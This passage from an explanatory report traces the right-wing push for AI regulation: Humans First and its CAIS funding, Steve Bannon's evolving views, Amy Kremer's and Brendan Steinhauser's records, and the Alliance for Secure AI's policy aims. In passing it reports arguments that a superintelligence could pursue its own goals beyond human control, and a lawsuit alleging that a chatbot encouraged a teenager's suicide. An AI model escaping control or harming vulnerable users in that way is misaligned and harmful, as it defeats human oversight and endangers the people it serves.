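Berrien's other evidence was out of date. The article cited NBC News on organisers who had worked for the Sunrise Movement and Kamala Harris's campaign, but NBC had described the group as it was in March, when it was nonpartisan. Berrien also treated the word "nonpartisan" as a retreat from the group's "America First" position, but Humans First had used the word before it adopted that position and dropped it in April.

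In July, Schmad (2026) reported in the Fox News article *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests against data centres. Curtis, writing for the conservative site Townhall, concluded that the group was lying when it called itself conservative.

The Green Party's presence weakens the conservative label, but if anything it suggests that the protests were genuine, since a sponsor staging a conservative uprising would presumably have kept the Greens away. According to Transformer, Humans First had invited local groups to sign themselves up, and the protesters its reporter met in New Jersey included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Local people turned out for their own reasons, though they did so under a name that CAIS had helped to create.

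Logan Dobson of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory claimed that the protesters in photographs posted by Humans First were AI-generated. Transformer reports that this was apparently incorrect but doesn't explain how it checked.

The largest number in the dispute comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group. It estimates that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic spent $5.9 billion over six years. Very little of this has any known connection with Humans First. The estimate counts $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds global health and scientific research. It also includes donors such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings. The grants to CAIS that Transformer counted are less than 0.2% of the $5.9 billion.

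The Bull Moose Project also described the sum inconsistently. Buzzetti wrote in a press release for the same study, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, that the groups had spent $6 billion supporting "Democrats and left-wing causes". But the study's summary puts political giving at just over $611 million, about a tenth of the total.

Its more relevant allegation, according to the Washington Examiner, was that the effective altruist movement had retained half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". Schachtel attributes the same tactic to the founders of Humans First. But the newspaper does not report that Kremer or anyone else at Humans First was among them, and Kremer insists that she is "not for sale".

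### The critics' own interests

Several people who accuse Humans First of hiding its backers work for organisations that don't disclose theirs, or have money at stake in AI. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which promotes Trump's AI agenda and is run by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. Sacks welcomed the group's launch. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reported that the group claimed to have $100 million and that its legal form lets it keep its donors secret. The group announced its launch at the end of March, around the time of Schachtel's first essay. Transformer didn't identify Schachtel as an adviser until August, so he may have taken the job after writing the essay.

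Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille, runs Build American AI. NonZero describes it as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million. Andreessen's investment firm also backs the super PAC. Dobson works for Targeted Victory. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found that a co-founder of the firm helps run Leading the Future and that Leamer used to be a vice president there. Musk owns an AI company that mandatory vetting would cover.

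Leamer responds that the journalists have funders too, including Coefficient Giving in Transformer's case. In a statement printed in Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, Leamer said Transformer's backers were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Leamer did not provide a list of Build American AI's donors when Transformer asked. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* made the same complaint about other reporting supported by grants from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer.

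Transformer's funding is a reason to read it carefully, especially where it plays down the controversy. In August it wrote that criticism of Humans First "isn't widespread" and mostly appeared on X and in private conversations in Washington, although Sacks's post had reached a very large audience. But Transformer also published the most awkward facts about the group's money, including the unpaid loan and Kremer's refusal to say how large it was, which a publication trying to protect Humans First would have had good reason to leave out.

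### Does the group's origin count against the letter?

A test that catches a model helping someone build a bioweapon is equally useful whether a Tea Party organiser or a Facebook billionaire suggested it. The letter's argument that companies shouldn't judge their own products also doesn't depend on who funded the letter. By the same reasoning, the AI industry's money doesn't make Schachtel wrong, and Schachtel was right that CAIS staff founded the group.

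The origin matters more when people use the letter as evidence of what conservatives want. An unprompted letter to Trump from 60 of his supporters would be a fairly strong sign of discontent in his movement. It is a weaker sign when the organiser is a group that AI safety professionals created partly to reach conservatives, even if every signatory agreed with every word.

Readers can't check the signatories' accusation about foreign sales of AI models, so the signatories' reliability matters more than usual. The signatories also didn't specify who would write the tests, so a government that accepted their proposal would have to decide. If it asked CAIS for help, it would need to examine CAIS's donors as closely as it would an AI company's investors.

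## What had Steve Bannon said about AI before the letter?

Steve Bannon gave airtime to religious objections to AI for years before he campaigned to regulate it. In 2025 he took up the issue of job losses and defended state AI laws, and that October he signed a call to prohibit the most advanced systems. By May 2026 he wanted new models to require federal approval before release.

Bannon is a former naval officer and investment banker who ran the right-wing news site Breitbart before he joined Trump's White House. He has hosted *War Room*, a daily broadcast, since 2019, according to Becker's *Steve Bannon*. OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025) reports that he went to prison in 2024 rather than cooperate with a congressional investigation of Trump's attempt to overturn his 2020 election defeat. Nguyen writes in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, an article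 for The Verge, that the show is built to get its audience to pressure Republicans while a vote is still open.

### Joe Allen and transhumanism

Bannon's show *War Room* began covering AI largely through its coverage of transhumanism. Joe Allen, who later helped start Humans First, was the show's "transhumanism editor". In one segment he linked the ideas of Elon Musk and the musician Grimes with the occult, according to Salvo's *The Theocracy of Machines*.

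Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's book, *Dark Aeon* (2023), and published it under the show's imprint, War Room Books. *Dark Aeon* covers subjects from mRNA vaccines to billionaires who hope to become cyborgs. Allen writes that transhumanism is "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". He counts the billions of people who use smartphones as its present stage and expects people to wire their brains to AI systems later. This definition is broad enough to include nearly everyone who listens to *War Room*, and would be little use in drafting a law. Blaze Media quotes a more common definition from Allen, the quest to use science and technology "to go beyond the human".

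His main objection to AI is religious. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, quotes him calling it "among the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. Christianity teaches that God made humans in his own image. Allen thinks AI developers are making an image of the human mind and then intend to make something greater, "something that's a de facto God". They would be taking God's place as creator and giving his authority to their product. Allen, who describes himself as a heterodox Christian, thinks even a committed atheist should find this disturbing. An atheist could still object to a few companies building something that people will obey and can't overrule.

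Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would wipe out humanity, probably as a side effect of pursuing some goal of its own. Allen was never convinced that AI will bring collective ruin, and his objection doesn't depend on it. If engineers could prove that a superintelligence would stay kind and obedient forever, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main reason to oppose it, but Allen would still have his. He might even be more worried, since people would be readier to worship a machine that treated them well.

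The vetting Bannon later requested would therefore not satisfy Allen's objection, because a model could pass every test for hacking and bioweapons and still be a step towards the de facto God.

Bannon seems to hold the religious view more strongly than Allen does. Allen told Salon that when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, he meant it "in a much more literal sense" than Allen would. In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* in December 2025, Bannon said that the Holy Spirit is what makes people like God, "and now this is man doing it". He added, "We are summoning the demon," a line borrowed from Musk, one of the men he was attacking. Musk had used almost the same words about AI in 2014.

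His interviewer, Jon Stokes, is a Christian who builds AI writing tools and does not believe that superintelligence is coming. Stokes compared talk of it to boys frightening each other with ghost stories around a campfire. That is a reply to the prediction, but it has less force against Allen, who objects to what developers are trying to build whether or not they succeed.

Allen has since used language closer to MAGA's other concerns. At a debate in Dallas after leaving *War Room*, he called a data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants", according to Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*.

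### A Luddite who wanted regulation

Bannon gave a fuller account of his views to The Harvard Salient, a conservative student publication, in early 2025. He said he admired what the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, had tried to do. But he said that a political movement has to keep up with technology "in the age of the algorithm", and his own success depends on doing so.

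Bannon was less worried about AI alone than about its combination with gene editing, robotics, quantum computing and advanced chips, which he thought would soon produce "enhanced" human beings. If a tenth of families bought brain implants or designer babies, he argued, parents with religious objections would give in for fear that their children would fall behind. He guessed that at least a third of people would agree. The pressure he described is plausible, and it explains why he didn't think a religious revival would be enough. "You're going to need some regulatory apparatus," he said.

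Bannon wanted some form of regulation more than a year before the letter, but he didn't say what it should cover or whether the federal government or the states should run it. He was more specific about the size of technology companies, complaining that Google, Facebook and Amazon had no real competitors because the Justice Department had let them become monopolies, and that their owners now wanted taxpayers to fund their AI projects.

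In the same interview he predicted that AI would soon eliminate the kind of entry-level office and technology jobs that people do in their twenties. He returned to this in late May 2025, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. "We have to get ahead of this," Bannon said on *War Room*, as quoted in Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act*. He said the country would otherwise have mass unemployment, especially among people under 30.

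Bannon was relying on a forecast by an executive he distrusts. Stokes notes that Amodei has a financial reason to make such forecasts, because they imply that Anthropic could one day sell a substitute for nearly all human labour. But Stokes also says his own company no longer hires junior programmers because AI tools do their work. One company's hiring is weak evidence for mass unemployment, but it fits Bannon's narrower claim about first jobs.

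Trump's working-class voters did not hold most of these jobs. The conservative activist Charlie Kirk argued at the time that people who work with their hands would probably be spared, and that AI would first hit college graduates, who increasingly vote Democratic. Bannon had also told the Salient that blue-collar jobs were not the ones disappearing. He was warning more about a whole generation's prospects than about his own side's voters.

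Bannon was inconsistent about what should be done about AI. In May he said that AI might have "tremendous upside" but had to be "reviewed, thought through". Soon afterwards, according to Salon, he called Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman horsemen of the apocalypse and said of their work, "It must be stopped." By early July he was telling Nguyen, "I'm not against AI." He said he opposed "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people", whom he named as Altman, Musk, Amodei and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser.

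### The fight over the ban on state laws

Bannon made that last remark after the biggest political victory he had won on AI. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", with a clause that barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Under the Senate's version, states that regulated AI would lose access to a $500 million fund. Supporters of the ban argued that companies couldn't innovate under 50 sets of rules. Critics replied that Congress had passed no rules of its own, so a ban on state laws might leave AI with almost none.

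Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic of the ban, agreed on a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, its chief sponsor. The new text cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and performers. On Monday 30 June, Bannon thought the matter was settled, according to Nguyen. Then Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, called and asked for the first hour of *War Room* to attack the deal, which he considered worse than the original.

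Bannon agreed, and the two men campaigned all day. Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn and told her that his audience would support her and that she didn't have to compromise. Around 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had changed her mind, two hours before she confirmed it. She then filed an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. the next day.

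Republican staff members and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved all the credit for this. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned against the ban, agreed with their account. Blackburn's office, however, disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to abandon the compromise.

Blackburn also had other reasons to change her mind. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that on Sunday night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not protect the laws she cared about. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon and Davis were making their calls. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected to the ban. Bannon probably made it safer for a Republican to vote against the ban, but we can't tell from the timing whether Blackburn would have changed her mind without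 him.

The lopsided vote also exaggerates how many senators opposed the ban. Republicans held 53 seats. Once Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul sided with the Democrats, the Senate was tied, and Susan Collins of Maine broke the tie. The remaining Republicans then had no reason to defend a ban that was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. Perrigo and Chow (2025) add in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* that Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote to keep the ban, may have done so by mistake.

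Trump's silence helped too. Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Supporters of the ban hoped all night for a statement from Trump, but he never made one. Bannon and Davis had beaten Cruz, Sacks and much of the technology industry, but Trump had not yet opposed them.

### From NatCon to a ban on superintelligence

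That September, speakers at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) attacked AI. Nguyen reported that Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, called AI developers "betrayers of our species" and urged a holy war against them. Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy activist, said that transhumanism came from "the pathetic boardrooms of hell", but she also called AI a powerful tool and wanted America to stay ahead of its adversaries.

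Bannon, who gave the closing remarks, was milder than Miller. He said that AI could have "tremendous upsides", but that its dangers were a "bottomless pit" that nobody understood. He did not want people in Silicon Valley "making decisions for the American people".

On 22 October he signed a short statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reports that the institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The other signatories included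 Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The October statement went further than the letter to Trump in one way, because it would stop companies from developing superintelligence at all, while the letter would let them train it and then apply for permission to release it. But the statement did not restrict existing products. A company could keep selling a model that helped criminals break into banks, provided the model fell short of superintelligence. The statement also named no authority to decide when scientists agreed or how much public support was enough.

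Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures. For Bannon, it also fitted the religious objection, since superintelligence is what Allen had described as "greater than the human mind". Bannon could sign it alongside scientists who feared extinction without sharing all their reasons.

Two weeks later he attacked the people who run AI companies. "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything," he said on *War Room*, in a clip Media Matters published as *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”* (2025). He called them totally incompetent outside "a very narrow area of tech". That is consistent with his warning that they are about to transform the human species, because people can be skilled enough to build a powerful system without being good at judging what it will do to others.

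### Opposing Trump's policy without opposing Trump

In November 2025 Trump and Bannon took opposite sides on a new block on state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. He and Sacks led the effort, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Trump endorsed it on social media and complained of "overregulation by the States".

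The next day Bannon accused the supporters of trying to slip the measure through "in the dark of night". He said that someone who wanted a licence to do nails on Capitol Hill faced more regulation than the leading AI companies, according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. The comparison is fair on licensing, because a nail technician needs permission to start work, while an AI company could release a model without it. It is otherwise rhetorical, since AI companies are subject to general laws on fraud, contracts and much else.

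Congress left the block out of the defence bill, and Trump issued his December executive order against state AI laws instead. Other Republicans who disliked the order held back from criticising him directly. Raw Story, summarising a report in The Hill, described Bannon as "especially outspoken".

Bannon is a devoted supporter of Trump, and when they disagree, he has often blamed the people around Trump. OPB described an early example from January 2025, when Trump moved his inauguration indoors. Bannon wondered on air whether soft Silicon Valley "oligarchs" were responsible, and doubted that Trump had approved the change until his producer read out Trump's post announcing it. On AI, he has had more reason to blame advisers, because Sacks did promote the policy. By November, though, Trump was arguing for it himself.

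Bannon also presented his criticism as political advice. In December he warned that Trump's push for fast and lightly regulated AI was a trap that would unite left and right against the president, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025). Axios made a similar point about the party, writing that voters would see Republicans as the AI party because Trump was "the AI president", even if Bannon and Hawley objected. Framing his criticism as advice lets Bannon attack the policy and remain loyal, but Trump can easily answer that he understands his own voters better than Bannon does.

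In the December interview with Stokes, Bannon dismissed the right's quarrel over Israel as "high school cafeteria" stuff and called AI "the central issue of our time". He framed it as a question of whether "the tech bros" or the American people would run the country. He has also used weaker arguments when they suited him. According to Stokes, Bannon readily tells reporters that AI is draining the country's aquifers. Stokes answers that all American data centres together use about 0.2% of the country's fresh water. Data centres could still seriously strain the water supply in a dry county, but that doesn't support a claim about the whole country.

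### The Pro-Human Declaration and the "next level"

Allen attended the New Orleans conference in January 2026 that produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Nguyen reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that Allen was surprised by how quickly people with such different politics agreed. He told the group that nobody could engineer a "pro-human movement" and that "the only thing you can do is inspire it".

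The Future of Life Institute published the declaration on 4 March. Bannon endorsed it as an individual, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Its labour supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the AFL-CIO itself, according to a correction to Nguyen's article.

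Several of the 33 principles match what Bannon had been saying for a year. They oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts, and they repeat the call to prohibit superintelligence. The most important principle for the later letter covers highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control. An independent overseer with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override, not industry self-regulation" would have to review such systems before anyone develops them. Chatbots would also need testing before release, "like drugs", for harms such as encouraging suicide.

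Two months before he signed the letter, Bannon had therefore endorsed the idea of an outside body with the power to refuse an AI system. He had not necessarily endorsed every detail, because Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) asks signatories only to agree with "the spirit" of its principles. It names no agency and makes no request to any particular official.

The letter turned a general principle into a specific request to Trump. "This letter takes us next level," Bannon told Axios. In the summer of 2025 he had defended the states against Washington, partly because they were the only governments likely to restrain AI companies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May 2026 the White House was itself preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models. Bannon was asking for federal approval when officials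 might plausibly agree to some of it.

A person can support both state laws and federal approval of AI models. A federal agency could check models for bioweapons knowledge while Tennessee protects its musicians and Florida its children. But a federal approval requirement would weaken one of the best arguments for state laws. In 2025 Blackburn could say that the states had acted because Congress had not. If the federal government examined every frontier model, companies would have a stronger case for asking the states not to regulate the same risks.

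### What about China?

Bannon is a fierce opponent of the Chinese Communist Party. In his interview with the Salient he suggested, without evidence, that the party might have created and released Covid-19 because it feared a second Trump term. Someone who thinks the party capable of that has strong reasons not to want it to lead in AI. Yet he has supported measures that would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

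He answered in that interview that technology executives were using China as an excuse. He said they told the public that the Communist Party was ahead so that the government would give them $500 billion and not break up their companies. He did not claim that the danger was imaginary. "We've been put in a horrible situation," he said, and he blamed the executives for it because the country had trusted them with its technology.

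This is a reason to be suspicious of the companies. An executive may exaggerate China's progress to win subsidies, but China may still overtake the United States if American companies have to wait. Cruz made this case when he lost the vote on state laws and said the result would please China.

Other conservatives have offered better replies than Bannon's. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told AP that everyone in the movement wanted to beat China but that they had "different prescriptions for doing so". Michael Toscano, who runs a technology programme for the Institute for Family Studies, questioned at NatCon whether winning was worth giving up a happier future for Americans' children.

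Bannon's wish to beat China is much harder to reconcile with the October 2025 statement than with the letter to Trump. The statement did not mention other countries, so an American ban on superintelligence could leave China free to build it first. Vetting might delay each of an American company's models by a few weeks or months, depending on how quickly officials worked, but the company could keep training the next one in the meantime.

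## What had Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser said about AI before the letter?

Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser both organised protests in 2009 for the Tea Party, a conservative movement against government spending and party elites. Steinhauser later recommended Kremer to the people setting up Humans First. By then he had been running an AI safety nonprofit for about six months, but Kremer had no known public record on AI.

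Steinhauser recommended Kremer for other reasons. "She's a woman of action, she inspires others to take action," he told Transformer, and he praised her ability to get a message across in the media. The group already had the backing of AI specialists at CAIS.

The letter looks a little odd given their Tea Party past, because the movement wanted a smaller federal government and the letter asked Trump to give Washington a new power over private companies. But Tea Party activists were also furious about bank bailouts and about politicians they thought rich donors had bought, and Kremer draws on that anger when she talks about AI.

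### Kremer's career

Kremer was a Delta Air Lines flight attendant who gave up her job to raise her daughter. In 2009 she helped found Tea Party Patriots, then left within months for Tea Party Express, which held rallies on bus tours across the country. On her blog she promoted the false claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States.

Kremer backed Trump in 2016 and co-founded Women for Trump, but she had little success as a fundraiser or candidate. Women Vote Trump, a super PAC she helped start, aimed to raise at least $30 million but had raised $26,813 by the following March. In 2017 she ran for Congress in Georgia, promising to cut regulations that stifled job growth, and won 351 votes. Her fundraising record matters to Humans First because it needs new donors to repay its loan from CAIS.

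Kremer has been much better at drawing crowds. In 2019 she and her daughter Kylie founded Women for America First, which protested against Trump's first impeachment and later against Covid stay-at-home orders. After the 2020 election the organisation started a Facebook group called "Stop the Steal", which gained 320,000 members in 22 hours. Facebook removed it after members posted death threats and called for civil war. At a protest that month Kremer criticised Facebook, the ticketing site Eventbrite and the email service Mailchimp for taking down her event listings.

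Women for America First then hosted the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, after which Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Kremer helped obtain the permit, which named her daughter as the person in charge. She spoke at the rally but did not take part in the attack. Afterwards she condemned the violence and blamed it on a few bad actors. The House committee investigating the attack subpoenaed her that September.

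In May 2024 Georgia Republicans elected Kremer to the Republican National Committee, the party's governing body, so she held party office when she asked Trump to change course on AI. When he endorsed Katie Britt for the Senate in Alabama in 2022, she had said he was out of touch with his base.

### How Kremer came to AI

Kremer's first known public work on AI was the Humans First campaign for Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which Spitfire News reported in March 2026. She doesn't seem to have published any strong views on AI before the campaign.

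Kremer has given several reasons for getting involved. One was the "monster of social media" and the lack of regulation, according to the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a reprint of Mickle's New York Times report. In a Washington Examiner interview published the day the letter became public, she spoke of chatbots that manipulated children and of adults who got help from AI to commit crimes or take their own lives. She was also horrified to learn how much money AI companies were spending on lobbying.

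Someone who thinks the government stood by while social media harmed children will want it to act sooner on chatbots. Of these reasons, only the worry about criminals leads towards testing frontier models for dangerous skills.

Kremer announced these concerns only after joining Humans First, which campaigns on them. She may have held them privately before then, but nothing she has published shows whether she did. She had distrusted technology companies for at least five years before she took the job.

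Kremer told the Washington Examiner that regulating AI was a "family-first" agenda and matched Trump's positions. She had a point about children, because the White House's March 2026 policy framework called on AI services to protect them, but it did not call for the government to approve models.

### Kremer's article of April 2026

Kremer gave the fullest account of her views in an opinion article for The Washington Times (2026) on 8 April, five weeks before Humans First sent the letter. She compared the AI industry to the establishment that had tried to co-opt the Tea Party. She also accused the industry's billionaires of having "censored conservatives for years" and now claiming to speak for them.

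Kremer had experienced what she called censorship when Facebook shut down her organisation's group, though Facebook did so over threats of violence. In March, Jordan Schachtel made an accusation against Humans First much like hers, but in his version the outsiders using conservatives were wealthy effective altruists. Both accusations assume that rich people can easily co-opt ordinary conservatives, and neither writer presents much evidence of what those conservatives thought beforehand.

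Kremer based her claims about data centres on conversations at the Conservative Political Action Conference in Dallas, where people told her they were worried about huge data centres near their homes and the rising cost of electricity. She gave no figures, and the activists who attend the conference are not a cross-section of the public. Trump had already conceded part of the argument. According to the Miami Herald, he issued a proclamation in 2026 that technology companies "must pay for the full cost" of the energy and infrastructure their data centres need. Utilities and the state regulators who set their rates will largely determine whether that protects customers from higher bills.

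Kremer wrote that Americans "are watching their work disappear as machines take over". She was describing the present, whereas Bannon has mostly warned about what will happen to young office workers. The Miami Herald article cites Census Bureau data showing that technology jobs fell by about 150,000 from 2022 through 2025. The data are consistent with her claim but don't show how many of those jobs AI replaced. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and had reasons to shrink afterwards.

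She was more specific about children, writing that some had killed themselves after chatbots manipulated them. She named no case, but the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, had told Congress about their son that September. His father said that a chatbot had encouraged Adam, and the family sued OpenAI for wrongful death, as Woolf reported. A lawsuit is an allegation until a court rules on it, but a legislator doesn't need proof that a chatbot caused a particular death to think that companies should test how their products respond to suicidal teenagers.

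After discussing chatbots, Kremer wrote that "Big AI itself" expected the problems to get worse and had "little clue how to solve them". She added that cyberattacks, help for terrorists and a complete loss of control over AI systems "threaten human extinction", which is much closer to CAIS's concerns than anything else in the article. The leaders of AI companies have indeed warned about the dangers for years. Sam Altman told lawmakers in 2023 that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

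But Kremer treats three very different dangers as one. A cyberattack could shut down hospitals without coming close to killing everyone. The argument that AI could cause extinction usually requires an AI that pursues its own goals and that people can't stop, and she doesn't explain why anyone should expect one. Sceptical readers couldn't assess the argument she had in mind, though readers who already feared extinction would recognise it.

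AI companies had warned that regulation would let China win the AI race. Kremer replied that the people who say this also want to sell China the computer chips it needs to win. This is a good reply to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which has pushed to keep selling to China, but it is unfair to Anthropic, which has supported limits on chip exports. Showing that some companies are inconsistent also doesn't show that their warning is wrong.

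She also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 80% of Americans were concerned about AI and 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it. These figures cover all Americans, so they don't measure opinion within the MAGA movement.

As a remedy, Kremer called for "commonsense regulations and safeguards", but she did not mention testing models before release or requiring government approval. Five weeks later she signed a letter asking for both. She may have left out the details because a newspaper column for activists is a poor place for them, or someone else at Humans First or among its allies may have brought her the proposal. Steinhauser's organisation had been calling for tests before release since at least February.

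### Steinhauser and the Alliance for Secure AI

Steinhauser comes from Flatonia, a small town in Texas. In 2009 he worked for FreedomWorks, a Washington group that campaigned for lower taxes and smaller government and helped coordinate Tea Party activists. He was a lead organiser of the march on the Capitol on 12 September that year, which drew tens of thousands of people.

Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House, called the Tea Party astroturf and pointed to its wealthy backers. Steinhauser had already lived through the accusation that critics now make against Humans First. FreedomWorks did provide money and professional staff, but the marchers' anger was real. Humans First may turn out to have a similar mix of professional backing and real anger.

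He later worked for more established Republicans. Senator John Cornyn hired him as campaign manager in 2013, and he ran campaigns for two Texas congressmen, Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul. According to The Alliance for Secure AI's *Staff*, he also founded a communications firm with his wife, Randan, and led advocacy campaigns on subjects from education to criminal justice. Like Kremer, he has more expertise in persuasion than in computer science.

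In June 2025 Steinhauser launched the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that tries to build bipartisan support for AI rules. A flattering International Business Times profile, *Shifting the Narrative*, quotes him complaining that people heard AI described as "a miracle cure" but rarely asked "what we might be giving up along the way".

The Alliance began with a six-figure advertising campaign around Washington. QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025), a repost of an article from The Hill, describes two advertisements tailored to different audiences. One used a clip from Ted Cruz's podcast in which Cruz asked Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity".

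The campaign started on 30 June, the day Bannon was urging his listeners to help defeat Cruz's ban on state AI laws. Using Cruz's own voice was clever because it reminded conservatives that the ban's chief sponsor had at least considered the worst fears about AI. There is no evidence that the advertisements changed any senator's vote. The Alliance has so far avoided a split like the one that ended the Humans First coalition, perhaps because it talks to both sides without asking them to work in the same organisation.

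Steinhauser explained to Woolf in autumn 2025 why AI troubles religious conservatives in particular. He said many of them believe that God made people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing should supersede them. He said the dispute on the right was about "man's place in the cosmos". He was explaining other people's beliefs, while Allen and Bannon argue for similar beliefs as their own.

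That understanding has been useful. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, became worried when a friend's relationship with an AI companion nearly destroyed a marriage. He hosted an hour-long discussion at his church with the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, the Alliance's companion organisation, which persuaded him that the technology had a dark side. Grayston has since spoken at other churches and helped write educational materials for faith leaders. The Miami Herald reported that he wants "common-sense regulation", almost exactly Kremer's phrase.

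### What the Alliance wants

The Alliance for Secure AI's *Our Priorities*, which was online by February 2026, says that advanced AI faces no consistent requirements for safety testing. It calls for baseline standards for evaluating models "before and after deployment". Evaluators would check whether a system behaves as its makers intended, look for potentially catastrophic risks, and make sure that people keep meaningful control over important decisions.

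The second round of tests is a sensible addition because companies often update a model after release, and outside developers connect it to new tools. A model that could only describe a cyberattack in laboratory tests might be able to carry one out once a customer gives it network access. The passages of the May letter that news outlets quoted concentrated on what should happen before release.

But a more important difference is that the programme, unlike the letter, would not require government approval. It also doesn't specify who would run the tests or what should happen to a model that fails. By signing the letter, Steinhauser endorsed a much stronger power than his organisation had proposed a few months earlier.

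The Alliance also wants clearer liability rules, so that companies would have to answer for foreseeable harm from their products. This could work well for harms like dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, since the victim can sue and the prospect of damages gives the company a reason to be careful. It works badly for a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, because no company could compensate the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it far less than the size of the harm should. Testing before release is more useful in such cases.

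The Alliance supports limits on selling the most advanced chips to China and wants to close loopholes that let buyers divert them. Testing requirements would fall mainly on American companies, but chip controls would slow China, so supporting both lets Steinhauser answer the objection that safety rules would make America lose its lead. This answer is incomplete because the controls delay China only until it can smuggle enough chips or make its own.

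The Alliance opposed the ban on state AI laws in Trump's 2025 budget bill and his executive order against such laws that December. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress set minimum rules and let states adopt stronger ones. Companies would not get the single national rulebook they had asked for, because a state such as California or Florida could still hold them to a stricter standard.

The Alliance also regularly raises child safety. It has criticised Meta and OpenAI for what it considers failures to prevent harm to children, and its programme calls for safeguards on chatbots that deal with vulnerable users. Peyton Hornberger, its communications director, told Woolf that worries about AI fall into "two big buckets", immediate harms and long-term or existential risks, and that state lawmakers were mostly working on the immediate ones.

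In March 2026 the Alliance launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts lost jobs for which AI was cited as a contributing factor. Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI* gives a total of more than 127,000 by April. The count could be too high if employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors would rather hear about new technology than falling sales. It could be too low if employers replace people with software without saying so. The site's name therefore implies more certainty about the cause than its method can provide.

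Even if the number is right, it is small compared with a workforce of more than 160 million Americans, and it gives little support to Kremer's description of a country whose jobs are already disappearing. It would be more useful as an early warning if the Alliance counted the same way for several years and the rate rose sharply.

### Who funds the Alliance?

Little is public about the Alliance's donors. The Miami Herald article reports that the Alliance for Secure AI Action receives donations from "some individuals with ties to effective altruism". It doesn't name the donors, give amounts or cover the main organisation. It also says that Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, have funded some of the established groups that newcomers to the movement encounter, but it doesn't say whether the Alliance is one of them.

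This connection is weaker than the one between Humans First and CAIS. Together with Steinhauser's part in recruiting Kremer, though, it is a reason not to count the two of them as entirely separate voices in the letter. It doesn't make Steinhauser a front for anyone. He had spent more than 15 years in conservative politics before founding the Alliance, and donors who care about AI safety would naturally give to a group that works on it.

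### Are they "anti-AI activists"?

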